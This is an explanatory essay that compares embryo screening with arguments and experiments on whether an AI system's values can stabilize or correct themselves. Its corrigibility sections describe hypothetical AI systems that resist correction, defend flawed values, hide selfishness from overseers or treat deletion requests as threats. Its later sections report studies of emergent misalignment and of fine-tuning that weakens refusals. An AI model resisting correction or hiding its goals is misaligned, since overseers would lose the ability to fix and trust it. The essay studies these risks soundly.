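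The womb could plausibly have evolved to screen embryos because doing so saves energy. *Human embryo implantation* (Muter, Lynch and colleagues, 2023) points out that pregnancy pushes a woman's energy use close to its physical limits, so ending a doomed one early saves a great deal. *New insights into mechanisms behind miscarriage* uses the screening hypothesis to offer an unexpected explanation for repeated miscarriage: some women's wombs may screen too little, so that poor embryos implant and survive long enough to cause a recognized miscarriage instead of a hidden loss. But a womb that only shed its lining promptly after an embryo failed would save much of the same energy. To demonstrate screening, researchers would need to show that the womb's response comes first and ends the development of embryos that would have continued without it. The evidence that embryos fail by themselves is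 much stronger, though the womb may also contribute.

### Embryos with a mixture of cells

If a chromosome goes to the wrong cell during a division after fertilization, only some of the embryo's cells are aneuploid, and the embryo is called a mosaic. *Mosaic human preimplantation embryos and their developmental potential* describes a trial with 1,190 couples in which neither the couples nor their doctors knew which embryos appeared to be mosaic. *Reproductive outcomes of mosaic embryo transfers* reports that 43.4% of transfers of normal embryos led to births, compared with 42.9% where 20 to 30% of the sampled cells seemed abnormal and 42.0% where 30 to 50% did. Miscarriage rates were also similar. Some families later had genetic tests, which found no abnormality traceable to a mosaic embryo.

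One explanation is that the embryo loses its abnormal cells. Muter and colleagues cite studies of mice and of human embryos in which normal cells gradually outnumbered aneuploid ones. Aneuploid cells may divide more slowly or die, and McCoy and colleagues note that developing embryos often leave severely abnormal cells behind when the others pack together. This would repair a surviving embryo through the same kind of selection that removes whole embryos. *Preimplantation chromosomal mosaics, chimaeras and confined placental mosaicism* argues that the death of whole embryos cannot be the main reason mosaics become rarer after implantation, since mixtures of normal and trisomic cells make up only about 1.1% of miscarriages.

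The trial is weaker evidence for such repair than it appears. Clinics sample only a few cells, from the outer layer that will form the placenta. Some "mosaic" embryos may have been entirely normal despite an ambiguous test result, and in others the abnormal cells may have stayed in the placenta. The trial also excluded embryos in which more than half of the sampled cells seemed abnormal.

### What a filter does to the failure rate

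Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 conceptions are faulty, and that 95% of the faulty embryos and 20% of the sound ones die before birth. Then 50 survive to birth, 48 sound and 2 faulty, so only 4% of babies are faulty, compared with 40% of conceptions.

The calculation is simpler in terms of odds. The filter multiplies the odds that an embryo is faulty by the ratio of the two survival rates:

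(40/60) × (0.05/0.80) = 1/24,

or one faulty baby for every 24 sound ones. If both kinds of embryo died equally often, the ratio would be 1, and the losses would do nothing for the quality of the survivors.

About 3% of babies have a major birth defect, such as a malformed heart or a cleft palate. This is close to the 4% calculated from the invented inputs, but that result depends heavily on the assumed death rate. If 90% of faulty embryos died instead of 95%, nearly 8% of babies would be faulty, and if 99% died, fewer than 1% would be. Many birth defects also occur in babies with normal chromosomes, so it is fairer to compare the rates of chromosome errors in embryos and newborns. These errors affect nearly 30% of five-day-old IVF embryos but, as McCoy and colleagues report, fewer than 1% of newborns. IVF patients are older than most mothers, so the fall in natural pregnancies is probably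 smaller, though still large.

Any process that filters out faulty attempts early, with little loss, can look far more precise than each attempt is. In the example, each birth takes two conceptions. This is sustainable because most losses come early. Muter and colleagues note that more than half of the losses after implantation go unnoticed and do little to reduce a woman's later fertility, and that 90 to 95% of recognized miscarriages happen in the first 12 weeks. The same filter would be disastrous if faults became apparent only at nine months.

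Because losing a faulty embryo early sets the mother back little, such losses may also weaken selection for accuracy. Carioscia and colleagues found that a common variant near the cohesin gene *SMC1B* raises a 40-year-old woman's risk of an aneuploid embryo by about 1.65 percentage points per copy. They calculated that selection should have kept the variant rare if a woman's reproductive success depended directly on how many normal embryos she could produce. But women who carry it do not seem to have fewer children, perhaps because they can usually conceive again after an early loss.

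Filtering removes faulty embryos, but the sound ones still need the buffering and repair described in earlier sections to develop so consistently. Filtering also removes only faults that interfere with survival before birth. Many embryos with three copies of chromosome 21, the cause of Down syndrome, survive to birth. A fetus can also survive in the womb without arms, so thousands of children with thalidomide injuries were born alive.

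## The claim that good values could stabilize themselves

The small-target argument assumes that nothing corrects an AI system's values once training has got them slightly wrong. Some writers on AI dispute this, arguing that a system with roughly good values would help people find and remove its remaining errors, so developers would only need to come close to the target. This correction would depend on what the system wants, meaning the outcomes it acts to bring about, whereas feedback and selection correct errors in embryos without any part of the embryo wanting a normal body.

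### An agent that helps with its own correction

The best-known version of this claim comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its overseers find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. Others use the word more narrowly, for a system that lets people switch it off.

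An agent that builds a successor or modifies itself will normally prefer a version that shares its current goals, since that version will do more to achieve them. An agent with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences will therefore pass the distortion on, and later copying errors may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it can predict that the overseer would want a more accurate successor. Christiano concludes that a range of similar starting preferences leads to acceptable results, so small errors along a series of AI systems do little harm.

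The agent's reason for deferring matters. Suppose its real aim is to cure diseases, and it obeys its overseer only because the overseer seems to want the same thing. Once they disagree even slightly about what to do, obedience becomes an obstacle to that aim. Christiano has in mind an agent that lets the overseer switch it off simply because the overseer wants to, so its deference doesn't depend on agreement about anything else.

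Christiano also expects such preferences to be easy to learn, because a system needs only a crude model of people to predict that they don't want to be lied to. Yudkowsky objected that this may seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan, so a system clever enough to deceive people could also predict that they would object. That seems right, but the prediction helps only if it controls what the system does.

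In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. Almost any other useful goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal from change. Harms argues that corrigibility doesn't, so a system that is almost corrigible should help its developers make it more so. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially nobody had tested the proposal in practice.

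### Whether human values have a basin of their own

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai points out that overseers can be wrong too. They might give too much weight to the ideology of their time, take no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or misjudge new situations, such as which changes to their own minds are safe. A corrigible system would then serve their mistaken preferences. For the outcome to be good, people and AI together would have to move from distorted values towards better ones, which seems to require a broad basin around human values themselves. The argument assumes that people can be wrong about their own values.

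If that basin exists, it also weakens the case for preferring corrigibility, because developers could try to give a system good values directly and rely on the basin to correct small mistakes. One reply to Dai was that corrigibility at least avoids making a first guess permanent. Dai answered that overseers who are unwilling to reconsider could make their mistakes permanent too. But if a system had learned people's values, including their attitudes toward changing their minds, developers might be able to examine what it had learned and notice the problem.

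In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), Roger Dearnaley argues that roughly good values correct themselves, at least in a sufficiently capable agent. Such an agent must understand that its goals may be wrong because fallible people built it, that those people would want its goals to match theirs, that any mismatch is therefore a design flaw, and that their wishes should take priority when they conflict with its own. From this it could work out that it ought to study what people value and adjust its goals accordingly.

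Dearnaley states the four points in 231 words, about a kilobyte and a half, and suggests that a developer would have to be very careless to get them wrong. If so, developers have to get far less information right than a full description of human values would contain. But 231 words are enough only for a reader who already understands words like "want" and "flaw", just as a genome is enough to build a body only inside a living egg.

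A language model probably has that understanding. The main difficulty is the last point, which is a motivation, while the first two are facts that a system could learn. People know that evolution shaped their desires to serve reproduction, and many use contraception anyway. A system could likewise know exactly what its makers intended and not care. Dearnaley asked GPT-4 about this, found the answers reassuring and inferred that the model was already inside the basin. The answers show that the model knew what people want from AI, but they are much weaker evidence about what would guide its actions.

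### The argument as four premises

Dearnaley's longer post, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), lists three requirements. With Dai's point about overseers stated separately, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent recognizes that its values may be wrong.
2. It wants them corrected.
3. The source of correction points towards the right values.
4. Corrections remove errors faster than new ones arise.

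Therefore, an agent that starts close enough to good values will end up with good values, or very nearly.

An agent cannot check its values for errors by consulting those same values, because an agent with consistent values will rank them above the alternatives. It needs some other standard, such as what its makers would want if they knew more. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a babysitting robot with instructions to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother blocks the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot with a fixed goal would try to leave anyway, while one that is trying to learn what she wants would take her screaming as evidence and change its plan.

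This second robot may not stay correctable. If it defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it believes it has learned all it can from her. If it has wrongly concluded that she always panics about fire, it may then ignore her with complete confidence. To stay correctable, an agent has to keep doubting its values while becoming confident about much else, which is hard to build into a system that learns.

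Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes how a kind motive could interfere with an AI system's desire to be corrected. In his example, a corrigible system studies its supervisor and learns how much she loves her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it comes to care about the friend too. It then decides that it will always help the supervisor unless she tries to hurt her friend.

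The exception might never apply, but the system is no longer fully corrigible. The exception is also hard to remove, because the system may treat a request to delete it as evidence that the friend is in danger, and repeated requests as stronger evidence. If the system had instead overestimated how much the supervisor likes opera, she could have corrected it by telling it so. The friend exception could be a smaller change to the system than the error about opera and still do far more damage, because it affects how the system responds to correction.

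A corrigible AI system controlled by an eighteenth-century government that approved of slavery would have become steadily better at serving that government's terrible values. If the government later changed its mind, the system would have followed, so corrigibility at least allows moral progress. But a powerful system would also influence what its overseers think. If it gave them mainly arguments they liked, their corrections would come to reflect its own errors, and they might be entirely satisfied with the result. Harms's proposal therefore also requires that the system not manipulate the people it serves.

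**Corrections that outrun errors.** Let d be the distance between a system's values and the right ones. Suppose each new version removes some of the error, c(d), and adds a fixed amount e:

d(next) = d(now) − c(d) + e.

The correction c should be largest at intermediate distances from the target, because a system near the target has little error left to remove and a system far from it no longer cooperates. As an example with invented numbers, let the correction at distance d be c(d) = 0.4d(1 − d/10) and the new error be e = 0.64. The two then balance at d = 2 and d = 8. A system that starts below 8 approaches 2, while one that starts above 8 moves farther from the target with every version.

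In this model, good values have a basin, but systems in it settle at a small lasting error rather than at perfect values. Correction removes at most 1 unit of error per version, so if the rate of new errors, e, rises above 1, the basin disappears and every system drifts away, however well it started. Large redesigns or rapid gains in ability could raise e that far. Dearnaley expects correction itself to be a major research project, which has to preserve each version's willingness to continue it.

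### How many directions need to be stable

Byrnes doubts that such a basin is broad. An AI system can change in an enormous number of ways as it learns, reflects or undergoes more training, and it has to stay corrigible through all of them. If there were enough kinds of change and they were independent, then, as with the 8,000 bits in the earlier calculation, the system would have almost no chance of correcting all of them, even if it were very likely to correct each one.

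The weak point is again the assumption of independence. A valley floor is lower than the ground in every direction because the same geological processes shaped all the slopes. Similarly, a single disposition to notice and report any loss of corrigibility could cover many kinds of change. Critics added that Byrnes's reasoning would also rule out properties that AI systems clearly can keep, such as being good at prediction.

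Byrnes answered that training measures and reduces prediction errors, whereas nobody has a formula that measures corrigibility. The stability of corrigibility would therefore depend on the system monitoring itself, and some changes might damage that monitoring or alter the system's idea of what corrigibility is. This is a good answer to the comparison with prediction, though it doesn't show that self-monitoring will fail. It does show that when a system relies on one safeguard, a single fault in that safeguard can leave many kinds of error uncorrected.

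Another reply is that only likely changes matter. Training and learning may move a system in relatively few of the possible directions, because most random changes would make it work worse. Christiano accepts that some tiny changes would turn a corrigible mind into a dangerous one. On this view, the task is to design systems whose likely successors all lie in the ravine. Byrnes was unconvinced that the likely directions are few, since each insight a system has while in use could change it in a different way. Nobody has counted the likely directions, and there may be many of them even if they are a small share of the total.

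The basin could also be wide in some directions and thin in others, a possibility raised in the discussion under Dai's post. One participant thought an agent might be able to correct its general habits of reasoning by seeing which ones work in practice, and could then use good habits to find mistakes about particular values. That would make the basin wide for people who took enough care. Dai replied that perhaps three people in the world were working full time on the relevant philosophical questions, so a good outcome would depend on the basin happening to be wide in every direction.

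### Whether the basin is only engineering

Jeremy Gillen goes further and argues that the metaphor hides the fact that engineers make the improvements. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he describes the supposed basin as ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a fault, understand it and fix it. A corrigible system doesn't interfere with this process, and may help, but its values don't improve on their own. The process stops when the engineers can no longer see any faults.

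Gillen's example is a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. There they can easily find and fix leaks or excessive drag. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no number of lake tests will reproduce that, so the builders need a theory of how waves, salt and rust affect each part. Testing an AI that has little power and has not yet learned much on the job is like testing the ship on the lake. The storm corresponds to the AI's situation after it has run large research projects, helped redesign itself and thought hard about its own goals.

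Fixing visible faults can also hide the underlying ones. The easiest way to stop bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but this may teach a system only to pass the tests. Gillen therefore expects the process to "run out of fuel" after fixing the detectable problems. Feedback in embryos has a similar limit, since it can correct a disturbance only if the disturbance affects the quantity the feedback responds to.

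One reader asked why a corrigible system couldn't report a problem as soon as it began to notice one. Gillen answered that such changes often happen too quickly for that, because a person who looks closely at a habit usually decides at once whether to endorse it. The reader replied that people who lose their religion often do so in stages over a long period, during which a pastor may notice their doubts and try to address them. Gillen agreed that this was a decent comparison and that correction could sometimes work this way. However, the person who is changing may be right and the pastor wrong.

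The ship example is strong evidence that passing tests is not enough when conditions are about to change, but much weaker evidence for Gillen's conclusion that this route to advanced AI is almost certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining many hidden faults and judging how likely each is, so another person could reasonably reach a very different figure.

Harms nevertheless came to agree with much of the criticism, while still considering corrigibility the most promising target. One reason was that a network might behave almost perfectly corrigibly, yet making it fully corrigible might require an entirely different kind of network. *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI?* contains the further objection that developers cannot train for corrigibility alone, because they also want the system to do useful work. The two kinds of training may conflict, and the training for useful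 work could then keep introducing new errors.

### Three things called a basin

In models of gene networks, a basin belongs to a particular set of states and a particular rule for moving between them. Writers on AI use the word for at least three different cases:

| Where the basin is | What changes | What might pull it back |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights during training | The network's parameters | The training signal |
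| A model's behaviour during use | The conversation, the task and any stored memories | Dispositions the model already has |
| A series of AI systems | Each system's design and training | Developers, with help from the current system |

The basin in the weights is the easiest to define, but its size can be hard to judge from its centre. In *kh's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer kh compares two craters that look identical around their deepest points, but one drains a far larger area because a valley leads into it. Similarly, two trained networks may tolerate small changes to their parameters equally well, even though training was much more likely to reach one than the other. A wide basin in the weights also does not imply good values, since the training signal may reward something else.

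A model's parameters usually stay fixed during use. In that setting, a model has a basin if it returns to its normal behavior after a misleading request or its own mistake. Christiano's argument concerns a series of systems in which each helps produce the next.

A system can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. A model might resist every attempt to talk it into cruelty and still become cruel after a little more training. Another might be easy to mislead in conversation but help its developers build a successor that is hard to mislead. These kinds of stability can even conflict. A model that resisted any training that would change its values would make those values more stable in its weights but prevent developers from correcting them.

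### Why stability can protect bad values

An agent that protects its current values will try to restore them after a disturbance, whether they are good or bad. Each set of values therefore has its own basin of attraction, and an agent with slightly wrong values will defend the error too, much as a two-headed planarian regrows its extra head. Evidence that a model keeps its values is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the values are good.

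Some bad values may be less stable than this suggests. A slightly selfish agent has no obvious reason to make itself more selfish, so agents that start close to selfishness might not move toward it. But selfishness could still persist, because a selfish agent has a reason to hide it from anyone who would remove it. Dearnaley thinks a strongly self-interested AI system is almost certainly outside the basin, and warns that training on human writing could easily produce such a system.

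A corrigible system does not protect bad values, because its overseers can easily change them. But if a dictator or a thief gained control of a fully corrigible system, it would accept their changes too. Developers could reduce that risk by having the system refuse certain changes no matter who asks for them. They would then have to get those refusals right at the outset, because the system would also reject later attempts to correct them.

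## What training experiments show about the stability of values

Researchers can test whether the training of today's language models has anything like canalization, though nobody can yet test a theory about how a superhuman AI system would correct itself. If it does, repeated training runs should produce models with much the same values, and those values should survive later disturbances. The timing of training may also matter, if values form early and then become hard to change.

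A language model starts with random parameters. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of general text. Post-training then uses far less data to turn it into a helpful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, by the developer or a customer. Researchers cannot read a model's values directly from its parameters, so they measure its behavior instead, such as which option it picks in a dilemma or how often it complies with a harmful request.

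### Whether repeated runs agree

Models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its data, are the counterpart of clones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some current models have a trillion or more. They measured how far two models' predictions p and p′ differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

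D = Σ p(s) log₂(p(s)/p′(s)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. If p gives two candidates chances of 90% and 10% while p′ gives each 50%, D is about 0.53 bits. If the models agree exactly, it is zero.

By about step 256 of training, the models had learned little more than how common each token is, and their predictions agreed closely. Between then and step 2,000, they began to use context and their predictions diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly moved closer together, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Every model's accuracy improved throughout, so two runs can both get better at a task while becoming less alike. The models agreed most on function words such as "the", less on nouns and verbs, and least on rare tokens, where they finished further apart than they began. Moral judgements depend more on nouns and verbs than on function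 words, so good average agreement could hide disagreement about values, though the study did not test for this.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared internal organization instead. They trained a small model, with 3 million parameters, four times, each from a different random seed. The model had 16 attention heads, the components that let it use earlier tokens. For many thousands of tokens in context, they estimated how strongly each head promoted or suppressed the token, then mapped tokens with similar profiles close together. All four maps had the same elongated shape, with the same kinds of token in the same regions and a "fin" of spaces that followed other spaces.

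The four models reached this common layout in different ways. Continuing repeated phrases depended mostly on two heads in one model and on a single head in a different position in another. The fin separated from the rest of the map during training in two runs but not in the other two. This resembles canalization, since the outcome varied less than the route to it. About 95% of the variation in the first model lay along one axis, which explains the shared elongated shape but not the matching regions. These models are too small to have anything we could reasonably call values.

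Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, came closer to testing values. They fine-tuned two existing models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. They repeated each run with five seeds and gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, four passes through the same data produced models that complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

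Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers rather than from the training, because a model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request once and comply the next time. For a model that complies with 78% of requests on average, the typical deviation due to this randomness is at most 2 percentage points. The average gap between the highest and lowest of five identical models would then be at most about 4.6 points. The observed gap was twice that, but it was also the widest of many. So the change was reproducible in direction but only roughly in size.

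All the runs in Fraser and colleagues' study also started from the same pretrained models. None of these three studies tested whether separate pretraining runs produce models with the same values.

### Whether trained values resist later change

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training pushes a model away from the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and that further fine-tuning tends to bring it back. They call this elasticity and attribute it to the amounts of data involved. A model with limited capacity does best overall by fitting its largest dataset well, so a disturbance mostly costs it accuracy on the smaller ones. Roughly,

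|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂,

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how far the disturbance moves the model's predictions away from each. Two springs joined end to end behave the same way, since the softer one stretches more under the same force. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as post-training, a little new training would erode the effects of post-training about 10,000 times as fast.

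The derivation assumes the model learns from all its data at once. Real training goes through the datasets in sequence, and recent data may have more influence. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect elasticity but does not reliably predict its size.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three snapshots of each during training. They then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower prediction error in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This is weak evidence that returning to earlier behavior is easier, because the earlier snapshots' answers may simply have been more predictable.

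The second test is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety scores fell faster at first in models that had trained on a larger number of safe answers, and the fall slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. Training on positive and then negative film reviews gave the same pattern. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the researchers were training the models on unsafe data the whole time. A model's parameters stay where they are when training stops, unlike a ball in one of Waddington's valleys, which rolls back without a push.

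If elasticity is real, the behaviour a model learns in pretraining is more stable, and an assistant's values are a departure from it. Fraser and colleagues' results fit this, since harmless data was enough to weaken refusals. The smaller model ended up much less harmful when they fine-tuned it on its own answers than when they used people's answers to the same questions. The loss of safety therefore seems to come from learning new content rather than from fine-tuning itself.

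In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also identified a pattern of activity inside the model that appears when it processes the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on narrow bad examples makes it more likely to act as a bad character in general.

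The models changed internally before they visibly misbehaved, much as cryptic genetic variation exists before anything exposes it. The pattern was already more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still passed the researchers' test. Misbehaviour appeared once bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

Reversing most of the damage took very little data. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the model that had learned to write insecure code. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5% of answers, even though the original training had nothing to do with health. The effects of this narrow good training spread beyond its subject, much as those of the narrow bad training had. On a broader test, however, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal levels after further training.

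Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that such reversals reveal much about a model's values. They alternately fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice were enough to end most of the misbehaviour, and a second round of bad advice hardly brought it back, so the model seemed to have become resistant. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice brought the misbehaviour back.

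They conclude that quick realignment largely disappears once response length is controlled. Their detailed results more clearly support the narrower conclusion that the apparent immunity was an artefact, because the model could still move in both directions after they matched the lengths. They tested one model on eight questions, with 50 answers to each. Wang and colleagues got quick reversals from two very different kinds of good data, so length is a less likely explanation for their results, though only a test with matched lengths could rule it out.

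Quick reversal is also ambiguous evidence for a basin around good values, because it may only mean that fine-tuning easily moves a model in any direction. Better evidence would be good examples restoring a model faster than the same number of bad examples, of the same length, corrupt it. Rao and colleagues saw a possible hint of this, since training on good advice required smaller changes to the parameters than training on bad advice. But longer answers might also lead to smaller changes.

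### Whether timing matters

In 2017, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* that networks that classify images can have critical periods much like those of kittens. They imitated a cataract by training a network on blurred photographs and then switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the network did not fully catch up, even after another 160 passes with sharp images. Its error rate could rise from about 6% to 18%. Starting with upside-down images did no lasting harm, so the effect depended on what the network had missed.

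Golatkar, Achille and Soatto found a similar effect in 2019. They showed that two standard techniques for preventing a network from memorizing its data help only if used early in training. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto later found critical periods even in very simple linear networks, which suggests that critical periods do not depend on the details of a particular design.

Language models don't always have critical periods. People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, but Constantinescu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models had no such difficulty when a second language came late. The researchers could produce a critical period only by making the parameters harder to change partway through training.

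Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether it matters how early in training a model is taught values. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, which added about half a per cent to the total text. Another model wrote the comments, judging the text up to that point against a written list of values called a constitution. One model received the comments throughout pretraining, a second only in the final stage of pretraining, called midtraining, and a third not at all. All three then had the same post-training.

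The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that the training had not targeted, in which an AI must choose between a safe and a risky action. In one, the AI can report fabricated results in a drug trial or hide them so that patients keep a life-saving drug. In models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, the early start reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points compared with the late start. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the reduction was 19 points. Compared with training without comments, the early start reduced risky choices by about 2 points in the smaller models and 18 in the larger ones, so the late comments had not helped the larger models with these dilemmas. The larger early-start model also gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority, while the late-start model and the model without comments favoured learning and creativity.

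The striking growth with scale was measured at only two model sizes, and the larger models had five times as much training data as well as more parameters. The researchers also inferred each choice from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

The early start did not help with everything. The late comments worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On the dilemmas, most of the early start's benefit appeared only when the post-training answers were in the same style as the comments. But some effects of pretraining appeared even without related examples in post-training. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the early-start model still cited that article 21% as often as usual,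 while the model without comments never cited it.

Minder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models did worse on the dilemmas and on questions about the constitution, but the early-start models kept their lead. Refusals weakened much more. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and an early start gave no clear benefit. When 3,000 safety examples were added to the chemistry data, the rate returned to about 2%. An early start seems to have made the models' choices in dilemmas more robust, but not their refusals.

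In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that data added late in training can have large effects, so there is less need to start early. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on 4,174 questions that each gave an AI system one good and one bad option. When about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well, the share of bad choices before post-training fell from 45% to 9%. On questions that had no matching documents among the invented ones, it fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the data helped much less.

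Before post-training, the documents had the largest effect when they came late. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did best, with 13.2% bad choices, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The first model was also trained on about ten times as many of the documents, so its small advantage may have come from quantity rather than timing. It may also have been chance, since each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, too much computing for the researchers to repeat the runs with other seeds.

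They also found that a model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI systems made fewer bad choices after post-training than one that had read only the ordinary data. This is evidence against the idea that a model simply keeps whatever it learns first. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

**An intermediate start.** In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and measured how often they produced harmful content. They added refusals, rewritten versions of harmful text that explained the danger, and in some runs tags that marked harmful passages. The models saw only safe text until these additions began, which was at the start of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Some models never received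 the additions.

With ordinary sampling, the models were usually safest when the additions began after 20% or 60% of training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. Sam and colleagues also tried a method that generates several possible continuations and discards those likely to lead to a harmful-content tag. With that method, models that had seen the tags from the beginning were usually safest, although starting later protected better against jailbreaks tailored to each model. Models with later starts had seen fewer safety examples, so timing and quantity changed together, but quantity alone can't explain why an intermediate start sometimes beat both an earlier and a later one.

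| Study | Parameters | What the researchers measured | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | Choices in AI dilemmas | From the start |
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | Resistance to jailbreaks | Late, with or without an early start |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Choices in AI scenarios, before post-training | Late |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Choices in AI scenarios, after post-training | Throughout, by 2 points |
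| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Harmful content, ordinary sampling | Usually after 20 to 60% of training |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Harmful content, filtered with tags | Usually from the start |

The kind of text each study used may explain their different results better than the idea that values form early and refusals late. That idea fits Minder and colleagues' findings, but Tice and colleagues also measured choices rather than refusals, and late data changed those choices a great deal. A document about how AI systems behave can change what a model predicts an AI system will do, and a model may update such a prediction easily at any stage. A first-person comment gives the model practice in judging many kinds of text by the same values. In Minder and colleagues' smaller models, third-person comments had little effect on how well the model followed the constitution, which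 gives this explanation some support. Nobody has yet compared both kinds of text at several starting times in the same model.

None of the three studies demonstrates a critical period for values. Achille and colleagues' network did not recover from the blur even after training on plenty of sharp images. But Minder and colleagues gave their late-start model comments only in a short final stage, and a longer one might have closed the gap. Their result fits a sensitive period, when training has an unusually strong effect, at least as well as it fits a critical period.

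### How far good training spreads

A model's values could be stable under further training and still fail to guide it in unfamiliar situations. Emergent misalignment suggests that values can spread surprisingly far, though the misalignment spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on bad advice or insecure code, then tested them on 822 varied prompts. Before fine-tuning, they had used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the bad data. The fine-tuned models tended to misbehave less on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour.

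The format of the training data also mattered. Models trained on bad content written as code misbehaved about half as often as models trained on the same content written as advice. Li and colleagues argue that this counts against the idea that bad training switches the model to an evil character, because models that were only told to play one misbehaved no matter how far the prompt was from the bad data. Wang and colleagues' experiments still indicate that a shared internal pattern contributes, but it need not be equally active in every context.

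Training for good behaviour can also have broad or narrow effects, depending on its content. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models, whose size is unpublished but which are much more capable than the small models in the timing studies. One test gave the models fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training on very similar cases improved scores on that test but did not improve results in separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training a model to advise *people* on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour on the test, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped.

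These results suggest that a model learns more general values from explanations and varied examples than from practice on the test itself. But they come from methods that worked, and others have been less successful. Tice and colleagues found that good documents in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment in their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

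## How far the comparison of embryos with trained models holds

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Predictions about larger models therefore still rely partly on comparisons with biology. Such a comparison can support a prediction only if its parts correspond, and people have matched the parts of biology with those of AI in two competing ways:

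| In biology | If training is like development | If training is like evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Training code and choice of data | Trained parameters |
| Development and learning | Training | Learning from the text of a conversation |
| Womb | Training environment | Prompt |
| Natural selection | Developers' choices of which designs and models to keep | Training |
| Birth | Release | No clear counterpart |

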